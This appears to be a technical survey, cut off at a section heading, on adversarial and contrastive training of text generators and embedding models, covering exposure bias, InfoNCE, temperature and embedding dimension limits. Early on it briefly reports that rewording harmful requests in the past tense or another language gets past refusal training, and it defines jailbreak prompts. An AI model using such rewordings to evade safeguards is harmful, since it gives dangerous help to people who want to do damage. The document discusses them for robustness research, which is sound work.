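# Adversarial and contrastive training for text generators: robustness and the detection of invalid outputs

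## What the two methods are and what each is asked to do

Contrastive learning and adversarial training are two ways of training a neural network. In contrastive learning, the trainer adjusts the network so that its internal vectors for examples that belong together are close to each other and its vectors for examples that do not are far apart. In adversarial training, the trainer looks for the inputs on which the network does worst and trains it on those. Both methods apply to text generators, such as large language models, which produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

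People use these methods on generators to keep outputs acceptable when someone is trying to spoil them and to reliably tell valid outputs from invalid ones. How well either method works depends a good deal on what "valid" means.

### What counts as a valid output

The same text generator can produce correct, incorrect and dangerous outputs. Asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it may correctly answer "1" on one occasion and answer "3" just as fluently on another. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten separate trials, and that other assistants of the time gave answers as high as "7". The generator may also refuse a plain request for dangerous instructions but comply when the same request is put in the past tense or in another language. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for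 LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) reports that rewordings this simple still get past adversarial training.

Correctness is agreement with the facts, and "3" fails it. Faithfulness is agreement with a source: a summary has to stick to its article, a translation to its original. Harmlessness means that the text gives no help to somebody who wants to do damage. These standards come apart easily. A summary that repeats a mistake in the article is faithful and incorrect. Dangerous instructions may be correct in every detail, which is what makes them dangerous. (The miscounted Ds fail on correctness and faithfulness at once, since the word is sitting in the prompt.)

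The meaning of robustness also depends on the standard. A classifier is robust if its label stays the same when the input changes slightly. Hu and colleagues point out that safety work on generators instead requires the model not to produce harmful content, whatever the prompt.

Judging an output ought to be easier than producing one, and Kalai and colleagues prove a version of this. They divide all plausible strings into a valid set V and an error set E, and define a yes-or-no task, "Is it valid?", on a half-and-half mixture of valid examples and random errors. The generator itself can do this task: count a string as valid if the generator gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Then

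error rate of the generator ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| and |E| are the sizes of the two sets and δ is a calibration term, normally small after pretraining. If both corrections are negligible and the yes-or-no answers are wrong 10% of the time, at least 20% of what the generator writes is wrong. The theorem concerns a generator acting as its own judge, so it promises nothing about a separate detector. And for arbitrary facts with no pattern to learn, such as strangers' birthdays, a detector that has only the same training text to go on should do little better than a coin toss.

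### Teacher forcing and exposure bias

A generator learns by predicting the next token of text that already exists. Suppose the reference text is "I took a long walk". Training takes the prefix "I took a", reads off the probability that the model gives to "long", and adjusts the model to raise it. The next prefix is "I took a long", even if the model's own favourite was "short". Over a text w₁ … w_T the loss is

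L = −Σ log p(w_t | w₁, …, w_{t−1})

and every w in it comes from the reference. Researchers call this teacher forcing, and Alsmadi (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in text analysis and generation*, credits it to Williams and Zipser in 1989. It remains the most popular approach in pretraining and fine-tuning, according to *Controllable AI* (2026), which also notes that the model's own generation never enters the loss.

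In use, the model has no reference text, so it continues from the tokens it has already written, including any mistakes. Training exposes it only to prefixes from real text, so an early mistake leads to prefixes that training never covered. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) named this mismatch exposure bias in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) concludes that the model therefore gets no practice in recovering from its mistakes during fine-tuning.

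An early remedy was to mix the model's own tokens into the prefixes. In *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) chose at random between the reference token and the model's guess at each step, and used the guess more often as training went on. On image captions, the BLEU score (overlap with reference captions in short runs of words) rose from 28.8 to 30.6, but it fell to 11.2 when they always used the model's guesses. Ranzato and colleagues noted that the target still comes from the reference. If the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has already written "I took a walk", it learns to write "walk" again. On-policy distillation, as *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) describes it, avoids this because a student model writes the completions and a teacher model supplies targets for the prefixes that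 the student actually reached.

Researchers disagree about how much damage exposure bias does. In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) compared a model's continuations of human-written prefixes with its continuations of prefixes it had generated itself. If errors accumulated, the human prefixes should have led to clearly better text, and the gap should have grown with prefix length. For a transformer (the architecture behind today's language models), the ratio of the scores for the two kinds of continuation stayed between 0.998 and 1.008 for prefixes of 20 to 60 words. Even after scrambled prefixes, the model recovered and produced fairly good text.

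In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found results closer to the original worry. They had models keep a running sum over many turns and planted wrong answers in the earlier turns. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as they planted more errors, and larger models were no less affected. Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not show this effect.

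Both results can be true. He et al. mostly scored how closely the text resembled human writing, and fluent but false text can score well on that measure. The running-sum task is the better guide to validity because each turn has one right answer, although it concerns whole turns of a conversation, while exposure bias concerns single tokens.

Teacher forcing provides no examples of bad output labeled as bad. Lee, Lee and Hwang (2020) give this as their reason for applying contrastive learning to text generators in *Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Conditional Text Generation*.

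### Embeddings and the idea of contrast

A generator represents text as vectors, or lists of numbers. Each token in the vocabulary has a token embedding, the vector the model takes as input for that token. The inner layers turn these embeddings into hidden representations, which also carry information about the surrounding text. A sentence embedding is one vector for a whole text. Lee and colleagues compute it by passing the hidden representations through one small layer and averaging the results.

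The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

sim(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity runs from −1 to 1 and does not depend on the vectors' lengths. For u = (1, 2) and v = (2, 1), the dot product is 4 and both lengths are √5, so the similarity is 4/5 = 0.8. Doubling v to (4, 2) leaves the similarity at 0.8.

Words with similar embeddings do not always have similar meanings. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, found that "bad" was the third-nearest neighbour of "good" in the word embeddings of a classifier pretrained to predict the next word. The two words fit the same slots in a sentence, so next-word prediction does little to separate them. This is a problem for detecting invalid outputs by their distance from valid ones.

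Contrastive learning addresses this problem directly by including wrong outputs in training and marking them as wrong. The trainer takes a source text, a positive example that belongs with it (such as a correct translation) and some negative examples (wrong translations). The contrastive loss falls as the positive example becomes more similar to the source than the negatives are.

### Three meanings of "adversarial"

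An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input or a hidden representation, computed to raise the model's loss. It need not involve an attacker. Miyato and colleagues, for example, used such perturbations only to make a text classifier generalise better.

In a generative adversarial network, the adversary is a second model, the discriminator, which learns to tell the generator's texts from reference texts. The generator learns to produce texts that the discriminator misclassifies. Alsmadi explains that with a perfect generator, the discriminator's accuracy would fall to 50%, no better than guessing. Because the generator learns to imitate the reference texts, a perfect one would also reproduce any falsehoods in them.

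The adversary can also be a person or another model, writing prompts that get a harmful answer from a trained generator. Researchers call these prompts jailbreaks. The adversary writes them in ordinary language and usually has no access to the vectors inside the generator.

### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out the form of adversarial training that later work builds on. They were working with image classifiers:

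min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_{δ ∈ S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ denotes the model's parameters, x an input, y its right answer, and S the set of changes the adversary may make. The inner maximisation finds, for each example, the allowed change δ that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation then adjusts θ to reduce the loss on those altered examples. If the loss is small for every δ in S, no change in S can make the model give a wrong answer. This guarantee covers only changes in S, and it requires finding the worst δ, which nobody can do exactly for a neural network.

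The cheapest approximation is a single step along the gradient g, the direction in which a change to the input raises the loss fastest. Miyato and colleagues scale the step to a fixed length ε:

δ = ε g / ‖g‖

With g = (3, 4) and ε = 1, the length of g is 5, so δ = (0.6, 0.8). This step raises the loss by about 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. A step of the same length in the direction (0.8, −0.6) would raise it by about 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. Random noise is a poor substitute for the adversarial step because, in a space with very many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the gradient. On film reviews, Miyato and colleagues measured an error rate of 7.39% without perturbations, 7.20% with random noise and 6.21% with adversarial steps (all on labelled examples). The adversarial steps also moved "bad" from third to nineteenth place among the neighbours of "good".

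A single step is accurate only where the loss is roughly linear. Projected gradient descent takes several steps, recomputes the gradient after each, and scales δ back to the allowed radius if it exceeds it. Suppose the radius is 1, δ is (0.6, 0.8), and the gradient there points along (1, 0). A step of 0.6 moves δ to (1.2, 0.8), which has length 1.44, and dividing by that length gives (0.83, 0.55). Despite its name, the method increases the loss, by descending on its negative. Mądry and colleagues use a variant that keeps only the sign of each gradient coordinate, so that (3, 4) becomes (1, 1). This suits a separate limit on each pixel.

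They also checked how good the approximation is. They ran the search from 100,000 random starting points around a single image, and it kept ending at nearly the same loss. They repeated this for several images. This is decent evidence that other gradient-based searches would not find inputs with much higher loss. Their best models still classified more than 89% of attacked handwritten digits correctly, but only 46% of attacked colour photographs.

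Miyato and colleagues train the model to give the same answer despite an adversarial perturbation. Lee and colleagues use perturbation for the opposite purpose, to create negative examples. They perturb the hidden representation of a correct output until the model assigns that output a low probability, and the contrastive loss then pushes the perturbed representation away.

### Why text is harder than images

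A pixel can be made very slightly brighter, but the closest alternative to a word is a different word. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) adds that altered text must still make sense, and that results depend heavily on how the software splits it into tokens.

Searching over actual words therefore takes a lot of computation. An attacker who may append 20 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 has 10⁸⁰ possible combinations. The set S is also hard to define. A small enough change to a picture of a cat leaves a picture of a cat, but changing "good" to "bad" in a review reverses the correct label, and training on the old label teaches the model a mistake. Limiting swaps to similar words does not solve this problem. *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) cites a count by Hou and colleagues, who found that 56.5% of their own attacks had changed the meaning of the sentence.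 Even changing one character can turn a word into another word.

Adversarial edits can change a prompt's meaning. This is a bigger problem for correctness and faithfulness than for harmlessness, because if the goal is to prevent harmful text for every prompt, it hardly matters whether the edited prompt keeps its original meaning.

Continuous adversarial training, the common way to avoid the search, perturbs token embeddings instead of words. A perturbed embedding corresponds to no word, so Miyato and colleagues did not claim that their method defended against attackers. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, tested this kind of training on large language models and found that it also protects them against attacks in real words, with about 1/299 of the computation that training on word-level attacks had needed. By 2026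 their method was an established starting point. For example, Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, keep its perturbations and change only how much weight each example gets. Models that score text have had less attention. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) found no earlier work on projected gradient descent as protection for reward models, which resemble detectors because they grade a generator's outputs.

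In practice the tools divide the work roughly like this:

| Tool | What it does | Main job |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive loss | Pulls valid outputs towards their source and pushes invalid ones away | Separating valid from invalid outputs |
| Cosine similarity of sentence embeddings | Measures how close two texts lie | Flagging outputs that lie too far from a valid one |
| Adversarial perturbation | Finds a small, damaging change to a vector | Robustness under attack; also a source of hard negative examples |
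| Discriminator | Learns to tell generated text from reference text | Making outputs resemble the reference |
| Hostile prompts | Try to draw out harmful text in ordinary language | Training and testing for harmlessness |

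## Training an embedding space with a contrastive loss

The data for contrastive training are usually matching pairs of texts, such as a question and a passage that answers it. For negatives, trainers usually use the other texts in the same batch rather than writing new ones.

### One training step

Take a batch of 1,000 questions, each with its own answering passage. A training step goes as follows.

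1. A language model computes a sentence embedding for each text. Ramanujam, Alonso and colleagues (2025), in *Large Scale Retrieval for the LinkedIn Feed using Causal Language Models*, fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 3 to match LinkedIn members with posts. They average the tokens' hidden representations and use the same model for both sides.
2. The training code divides each vector by its length, which puts all the vectors on a sphere of radius 1. The dot product of two vectors then equals their cosine similarity.
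3. The code computes the similarity of every question with every passage. From only 2,000 encoded texts this gives 1,000 matching pairs and 999,000 non-matching ones.
4. It divides every similarity by the temperature τ.
5. For each question, a softmax turns the 1,000 results into shares that add up to 1. The loss is the negative logarithm of the right passage's share.
6. Backpropagation works out how each weight in the model affects the loss, and the optimiser shifts the weights a little to reduce it.

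Wang and Isola (2020) point out in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere* that, without the normalisation in step 2, longer vectors alone could make the softmax arbitrarily sharp.

Researchers call the resulting loss InfoNCE. For one question it is

L = −log [ exp(s₊/τ) / ( exp(s₊/τ) + Σ_j exp(s_j/τ) ) ]

where s₊ is the similarity to the positive passage and s_j the similarity to the j-th negative. The calculation is the same as in next-token prediction, with the passages of the batch in place of the vocabulary. If all 1,000 passages have the same similarity to the question, the loss is log 1,000, or about 6.9. A loss that stays near this value is a sign that the embeddings carry no information about which passage belongs to which question.

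The older triplet loss takes an anchor (here the question), one positive and one negative:

L = max(0, m + s₋ − s₊)

The margin m is the amount by which the positive's similarity to the anchor should exceed the negative's. With m = 0.2 and a positive at 0.8, a negative at 0.7 gives a loss of 0.1. A negative at 0.1 gives zero loss, so the model learns nothing from it. Most random negatives are that easy, so triplet training depends on finding harder ones. InfoNCE replaces the margin with a softmax over all the negatives, which, according to Ramanujam and colleagues, often gives smoother optimisation at scale, making it the natural choice for large batches. The triplet loss still suits data that already come in threes, such as a question with a correct answer and one near miss. It also suits cases where a fixed margin is enough and pushing the negative further away would do harm.

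Both losses depend only on differences between similarities. If the similarities for a positive and two negatives fall from 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1 to 0.5, 0.4 and −0.2, neither loss changes. The model therefore learns to rank the candidates for each question, but neither loss sets a cut-off that holds across questions, which a detector of invalid outputs would need. Binary cross-entropy does set one, because it classifies each pair separately as positive or negative. Ramanujam and colleagues used it as their baseline.

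### How hard each negative is pushed

To see what InfoNCE does to each similarity, write it as

L = −s₊/τ + log( exp(s₊/τ) + Σ_j exp(s_j/τ) )

and differentiate. Let p₊ and p_j stand for the softmax shares of the positive and of the j-th negative. Then

∂L/∂s_j = p_j / τ and ∂L/∂s₊ = −(1 − p₊) / τ

The loss pushes each negative away in proportion to its softmax share. Since the shares add up to 1, the pull on the positive equals the sum of the pushes on the negatives. Wang and Liu (2020), in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*, derive these formulas and use them to explain what the temperature does.

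Here is an example with one positive and two negatives:

| | Similarity | Share at τ = 0.1 | Gradient at τ = 0.1 | Share at τ = 1 | Gradient at τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.8 | 0.731 | −2.69 | 0.416 | −0.58 |
| Near negative | 0.7 | 0.269 | 2.69 | 0.377 | 0.38 |
| Far negative | 0.1 | 0.0007 | 0.007 | 0.207 | 0.21 |

At temperature 0.1, the loss is −log 0.731, or about 0.31, and it pushes the near negative away about 400 times as strongly as the far one. At temperature 1, the loss is about 0.88 and the ratio is only 1.8. The ratio is exp(0.6/τ), where 0.6 is the gap between the two negatives' similarities and τ is the temperature.

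As the temperature τ goes to zero, InfoNCE approaches (1/τ) × max(s_max − s₊, 0), a triplet loss with zero margin, where s_max is the similarity of the closest negative. In the example, the positive's similarity is already 0.1 higher than the near negative's, so at τ = 0.01 the gradient on the near negative is almost zero (about 0.005). Wang and Liu tried this limit as a training objective, and their models learned nothing useful.

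A very high temperature pushes all negatives away equally, which also works badly. On ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, a classifier using the resulting vectors reached 48.1% accuracy, against 75.1% for InfoNCE at temperature 0.3. When Wang and Liu kept the equal push but applied it only to the 4,095 nearest negatives, accuracy rose to 74.3%. At least on images, most of the softmax's benefit seems to come from concentrating on hard negatives.

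### Alignment and uniformity

The loss pulls positive pairs together and spreads everything else out. Wang and Isola gave each of these effects its own metric:

L_align = E ‖f(x) − f(y)‖^α, over positive pairs (x, y)

L_uniform = log E exp(−t ‖f(x) − f(y)‖²), over independent random texts x and y

Here f(x) is the normalised embedding of x, E is the average, and α = 2 and t = 2 are common settings. Lower values are better for both metrics. The squared distance between two unit vectors is 2 − 2s, where s is their cosine similarity, so with α = 2 a positive pair with similarity 0.8 contributes 0.4 to the alignment metric.

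The uniformity metric uses an exponential because a simpler measure, the average dot product between the vectors of random texts, reaches its minimum whenever the vectors average to zero. This happens even if half the vectors are at the north pole of the sphere and half are at the south pole. The exponential version reaches its minimum only when the vectors cover the sphere evenly.

Wang and Isola then proved what happens to InfoNCE as the number of negatives M grows:

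L − log M → −(1/τ) E[f(x)·f(y)] + E_x[ log E_x⁻ exp(f(x⁻)·f(x)/τ) ]

The first term averages over positive pairs and is lowest exactly when the two texts in each pair have the same vector. The second compares each text x with random texts x⁻ and is lowest when the vectors are spread perfectly evenly over the sphere, provided that some encoder can achieve this. With M negatives, the actual loss differs from this limit by an amount of order 1/√M, so using a hundred times as many negatives cuts the bound on the error to about a tenth.

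No encoder can perfectly optimize both terms on a finite dataset, so training results in a compromise between them. Perfect alignment gives all versions of a training text the same vector, so N texts occupy at most N points, and N points cannot cover a sphere evenly.

The two metrics track encoder quality. Wang and Isola trained 306 image encoders and 108 sentence encoders, using neighbouring sentences from books as positive pairs for the sentence encoders. In both groups, the encoders with low values on both metrics performed well. They also trained a badly tuned image encoder further. Training it on one metric alone improved that metric but worsened the other metric and the accuracy, while training it on both raised accuracy.

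For text, though, the two metrics don't fully capture what makes an encoder good. Sentence encoders trained directly on them did clearly worse than contrastive ones, scoring 73.8% against 77.5% at judging film reviews and 81.0% against 83.9% on product reviews. An image encoder trained the same way slightly beat the best contrastive one (81.2% against 80.5%).

Neither metric measures which texts end up as neighbours, and the contrastive loss does not determine this either. Wang and Liu observe that two examples can swap places, together with their positives, without changing the loss. An embedding that groups paraphrases together can therefore have the same loss as one that scatters them. Any grouping by meaning or validity has to come from the encoder and the choice of pairs.

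### Collapse and over-separation

The simplest failure is complete collapse, in which every text gets the same vector. Alignment is then perfect, so a trainer who watches only the positive pairs will miss the problem, but the uniformity metric rises to 0, its worst possible value, and InfoNCE stays at log(M + 1). The negatives in InfoNCE normally prevent collapse. Wang and Isola produced it by weighting alignment much more heavily than uniformity. Quality held up well when the ratio of the alignment weight to the uniformity weight was below about 4.

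They do not prevent dimensional collapse, in which the vectors differ from each other but vary along only some of the available dimensions. Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, trained a standard contrastive image model with 128-dimensional embeddings. They computed the singular values of the embeddings' covariance matrix, which measure how much the vectors vary along each independent direction, and found that some had dropped to zero.

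The uniformity metric also reflects this failure, but less directly. With t = 2, vectors spread evenly around a circle score about −1.6, while vectors spread evenly over all 128 dimensions score about −3.9. The singular values are the better diagnostic because they also show how many dimensions are missing.

Jing and colleagues trace the problem to two causes. One is the way trainers make positive pairs, which for images usually means changing a picture at random (cropping it, say, or altering its colours). In a network with a single linear layer, the weights W change at the rate

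dW/dt = W (Σ_data − Σ_aug)

where the two Σ are weighted covariance matrices, one for the differences between examples and one for the random changes. Along any direction where the random changes vary more than the data do, the weights shrink towards zero. If this carries over to text, random word deletion that often removes "not" would teach an encoder to ignore "not", which would be a serious defect in a model that has to judge correctness.

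The other cause of the collapse is depth. In a network with two or more layers, each singular value of the weights grows roughly in proportion to its own size, so directions that start small stay much smaller than the others even when the random changes are mild. The derivations cover linear networks, but the collapse appeared in a full-size network.

*A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) reports that measures of dimensional collapse are good predictors of performance on later tasks. The evidence for text is harder to interpret. *From Topology to Retrieval* (2025) found a strong correlation between effective rank, an estimate of how many dimensions the embeddings use, and the share of relevant documents among a model's first 20 results. But the models with a high effective rank also tended to have longer vectors, which may explain much of the correlation.

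A third failure comes from a temperature that is too low. Nearly all of the push then falls on the closest negatives, and some of these are close because they mean the same thing. Wang and Liu measured this with what they call tolerance, the average similarity between examples of the same category. These are their results on ImageNet-100 (they reverse the sign of the uniformity metric, so that higher means more even):

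| Temperature | Accuracy | Uniformity | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 71.5% | 3.92 | 0.09 |
| 0.3 | 75.1% | 3.69 | 0.38 |
| 0.7 | 69.0% | 3.32 | 0.43 |
| 1.0 | 63.6% | 3.08 | 0.46 |

At a temperature of 0.07, uniformity looks excellent, but the embeddings of images in the same category are hardly more similar than perpendicular vectors. At 1.0, images in the same category stay close together, but images from other categories are also close to them.

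In Wang and Isola's experiments, the best contrastive sentence encoders used temperatures of 0.05 and 0.075, and the best contrastive encoder on ImageNet-100 used 0.07. These values do not transfer directly to other settings, because the right temperature depends on whether the nearest negatives are actually wrong. A low temperature helps if they are wrong answers that resemble the right one, and hurts if they are valid paraphrases.

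### The limit set by vector size

Even if training goes well, the embeddings have a fixed number of dimensions, which limits which documents a query can retrieve together. For example, suppose four documents lie on a circle, at north, east, south and west. A query is another point on the circle, and the system returns the two documents closest to it. Those two are always neighbours, so no query can return north and south together, or east and west. With a third dimension, the documents could sit at the corners of a tetrahedron, and a query could retrieve any of the six pairs.

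Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, put a number on this. Suppose that for every set of k documents out of n there has to be a query that scores each document in the set higher than all the others, by a gap of at least 2γ. Then the dimension d must satisfy

d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of such sets. The proof counts how many queries fit on the sphere. Queries for two different sets must lie at least 2γ apart, so balls of radius γ around them do not overlap, and a ball of radius 1 + γ has room for at most (1 + 1/γ)^d of them. For pairs out of 100 documents and γ = 0.1, the bound is log 4,950 / log 11 ≈ 3.5, so at least 4 dimensions. For sets of 1,000 out of a million documents it is 3,296. The largest embeddings in research use about 4,096.

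Weller and colleagues then tested how close training gets to the bound. They used InfoNCE to adjust the query and document vectors directly, without a language model and with full access to the correct answers. For pairs from 100 documents, they needed more than 18 dimensions, compared with the bound of 4. Extrapolating from small cases, they estimated that 4,096 dimensions would be enough for all pairs from at most about 250 million documents.

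Their test set, LIMIT, expresses the problem in plain English, with 50,000 short profiles of people listing things they like and 1,000 queries such as "Who likes quokkas?". Exactly two profiles answer each query, and the answers cover nearly every pair from a pool of 46 profiles. The best embedding models of 2025 struggled to place even 20% of the right profiles in their top 100. When the search was limited to the 46 profiles, the best model placed less than 60% of the right ones in its top two. BM25, a decades-old keyword-matching formula, came close to a perfect score on the full set. On the 46-profile version, it lost almost 90% of its score when synonyms replaced the keywords. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 queries correctly with all 46 profiles in its prompt.

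The embeddings are large enough for LIMIT. *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* (S, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites an existing theorem that 2k + 1 dimensions are always enough if each query has at most k relevant documents and the score gap may be arbitrarily small. For LIMIT, k = 2, so 5 dimensions are enough. Weller and colleagues themselves fitted the 46-profile version into 12 dimensions and accept that the models must have other weaknesses.

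*R^{2k} is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) derives tight bounds on the smallest workable dimension. The conference version also shows that if every set of k has to be retrievable from a much larger collection, the gap cannot exceed about 1/√k, however many dimensions are used. A gap of 0.2, which γ = 0.1 requires, is therefore impossible for k above 25. For sets of 1,000, the limit is about 0.032. With a gap of 0.03, Weller and colleagues' formula gives about 1,900 dimensions instead of the earlier 3,296.

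That is still a lot, and the true requirement may be higher. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) proved in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* that a number of dimensions proportional to k log(n/k) is necessary and sufficient for a gap of the best possible order. This requirement grows only with the logarithm of the collection's size, which explains why embeddings of ordinary size can search huge collections when k is small. But it grows almost in proportion to k, so dimensionality is a real limit for anyone who needs to retrieve arbitrary large sets.

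Bangachev and colleagues also found, in tests with freely adjustable vectors, that a sigmoid loss produced a positive gap in far fewer dimensions than InfoNCE. The sigmoid loss scores each pair separately, as binary cross-entropy does. Some of the 18 dimensions that Weller and colleagues needed for 100 documents may therefore be due to InfoNCE rather than geometry.

Other tasks can need more dimensions. *Provable Accuracy Collapse in Embedding-Based Representations under Dimensionality Mismatch* (2026) studies comparisons of the form "a is closer to b than to c", which a triplet loss trains on. Even if some high-dimensional embedding satisfies all of them, cutting the dimension below a constant fraction of the original can reduce accuracy to 50%, the same as guessing.

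### Why the models fail on LIMIT anyway

If five dimensions are enough, thousands should be too. One explanation for the models' poor results is that long lists of unrelated likes look nothing like their training data. Weller and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a model on similar profiles with different attributes, but the share of right profiles in its top ten rose only from almost nothing to 2.8%. S and colleagues fine-tuned on a random part of LIMIT itself and tested on the rest, and the share rose from about 1% to about 40%. The second test is easier because its training and test queries involve the same pool of profiles. This fine-tuning also reduced the models' performance on MS MARCO, a standard search benchmark, by more than 40%.

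In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) froze the document vectors and used the known relevant documents to search for the vector that would best retrieve them for each query. On nearly all of 20 datasets, these vectors retrieved more than 95% of the relevant documents. On queries not seen in training, trained query encoders rarely retrieved more than 50% and often retrieved less than 25%.

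The 95% figure is a loose upper bound. With few relevant documents and hundreds of dimensions, a vector fitted to the answers will usually exist, but an encoder has to produce its vector without knowing the answers. This does not easily explain the gap between training and test queries, however. On BRIGHT, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning, the fine-tuned Qwen3-Embedding-4B model retrieved 98% of the relevant documents for its training queries and 25% for new ones. On LIMIT, it fitted the training queries perfectly but retrieved only 6.8% of the relevant documents for new ones, although every relevant profile had appeared in training.

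Wikum and colleagues also proved that this can have a computational cause. They constructed a retrieval task that a small neural network could solve perfectly, but on which any learner that uses only averages over the training data needs exponentially many averages to beat chance. Gradient descent is a learner of this kind under certain conditions. They did not prove that LIMIT is such a task.

Models that keep one vector per token do far better. They match each query token with the most similar token in the document and add up the similarities. In Wikum and colleagues' experiments, a fine-tuned model of this kind found 99.8% of the relevant profiles for new LIMIT queries. S and colleagues offer an explanation based on a simplified model of a document as a list of n items. The chance that an irrelevant document outscores the relevant one falls exponentially in d/n with a single d-dimensional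 vector, but in d/log n with one vector per item, which is much faster for a list of 48 items.

A set of vectors also takes up more space than a single vector, so comparing the two may seem unfair. *Multi-Vector Embeddings are Provably More Expressive than Single Vector Embeddings* (2026) notes that earlier work had left open whether one long vector, with as many numbers as the whole set, could do just as well. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (2026) proves that it cannot for at least one constructed task, where a single vector needs exponentially many dimensions while a set of vectors needs only polynomially many numbers.

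LIMIT is relevant to judging outputs mostly because its queries depend on small details. To answer "Who likes quokkas?", a retriever must determine whether a text that mentions 47 other items also mentions quokkas. A false date is just as small a part of a long answer.

### How current text-embedding models are trained

Contrastive training is still the norm in 2026. Bangachev and colleagues describe the popular text encoders, from the early Sentence-BERT to Google's EmbeddingGemma, as transformers trained on pairs of queries and passages with contrastive or self-supervised objectives. In October 2026, Wikum and colleagues adapted Qwen3-Embedding-4B to new data using a version of InfoNCE that allows several positives per query.

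Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Conan-Embedding-v2*, describe a full recipe. Their model had the best average scores on the English and Chinese versions of MTEB, a broad benchmark for text embeddings, in May 2025. It has 1.4 billion parameters and produces vectors of 3,584 dimensions, and its training had four stages:

- They trained an ordinary language model on about 3 trillion tokens.
- They fine-tuned it on about 600 million pairs of instructions and answers, still with next-token prediction.
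- They reused the same pairs for contrastive training with InfoNCE, with the rest of the batch as negatives. An existing embedding model scored each pair beforehand, and they threw out those below 0.4.
- They fine-tuned on specific tasks with hard negatives, which they replaced during training whenever the model no longer found them difficult.

The last stage still used InfoNCE for retrieval and classification, but used the CoSENT loss for sentence pairs that people had graded for similarity. CoSENT compares one pair with another, so if sentences i and j should be more similar than k and l, the loss grows with (s_kl − s_ij)/τ. This uses the degrees of similarity, whereas InfoNCE divides everything into positives and negatives.

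The model also has to change how it processes text between the second and third stages. A generator computes each token's representation from the preceding tokens only, but an embedding should draw on the whole text. Li and colleagues make the later tokens available gradually during the contrastive stage because, they say, a sudden switch tends to leave training stuck in a poor solution.

Vector size also matters in practice, since a search system has to store a vector for every document. Ramanujam and colleagues, whose system picks 2,000 posts from hundreds of millions within a few milliseconds, use Matryoshka training. They compute InfoNCE several times, each time on a different number of leading dimensions of the same vectors, and average the results. The operator can then shorten the vectors without retraining the model. The shorter vectors still work for the task, but the dimension limits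 apply at their smaller size.

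## Choosing the positive and negative examples

A model trained with a contrastive loss learns the distinctions present in the trainer's pairs. Li and colleagues, who developed Conan-Embedding-v2, give a typical error in which the model assigns low similarity to a search for "3 fairy tales" and a text with "5 fairy tales". This is a mistake in a search engine, because the text would still be useful, but it would be correct in a detector of wrong answers. The loss has the same form in both cases, so the trainer has to produce the right behavior by choosing suitable positives and negatives.

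### What each kind of pair adds

In *SimCSE*, Gao, Yao and Chen (2021) tried many kinds of pairs on the same encoder. Their simplest version needs no labels. It passes each sentence through the encoder twice with dropout, a standard training technique that randomly sets a share of the network's internal values to zero (here 10%). The two resulting embeddings differ slightly and form the positive pair. The other sentences in the batch are the negatives.

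Gao and colleagues trained this version on a million sentences from Wikipedia and compared its cosine similarities with human ratings from STS-B, a benchmark of sentence pairs. The score is the rank correlation between the two, multiplied by 100. Dropout pairs scored 82.5. Making the positive by changing words worked less well. Replacing a word with a synonym scored 77.4, and deleting one scored 75.9. The two embeddings do have to differ, though. When dropout zeroed the same values in both passes, the score dropped to 43.6.

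The labelled version uses natural language inference datasets. For each sentence in these datasets, annotators wrote one sentence that must be true if the first is true (an entailment), one that might be true, and one that is definitely false (a contradiction). All the versions below also use the rest of the batch as negatives.

| Positive | Extra hard negative | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Same sentence, different dropout | None | 82.5 |
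| Entailment | None | 84.9 |
| Entailment | Contradiction | 86.2 |
| Entailment | Contradiction and "might be true" | 85.3 |
| "Might be true" | None | 82.9 |
| Contradiction | None | 77.6 |

Entailments added 2.4 points and contradictions another 1.3. Using the "might be true" sentences as negatives erased most of the 1.3-point gain. Those sentences would make better negatives for a model that judges faithfulness, since a summary should not add claims its source does not support.

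The encoder in the last row was trained to place contradictory sentences close together, yet it scored 77.6 on STS-B, more than one trained on sentences with a missing word. STS-B scores seem to depend mostly on whether two sentences share a topic, so a high score is weak evidence that an encoder can distinguish a statement from its denial.

### Where the negatives come from

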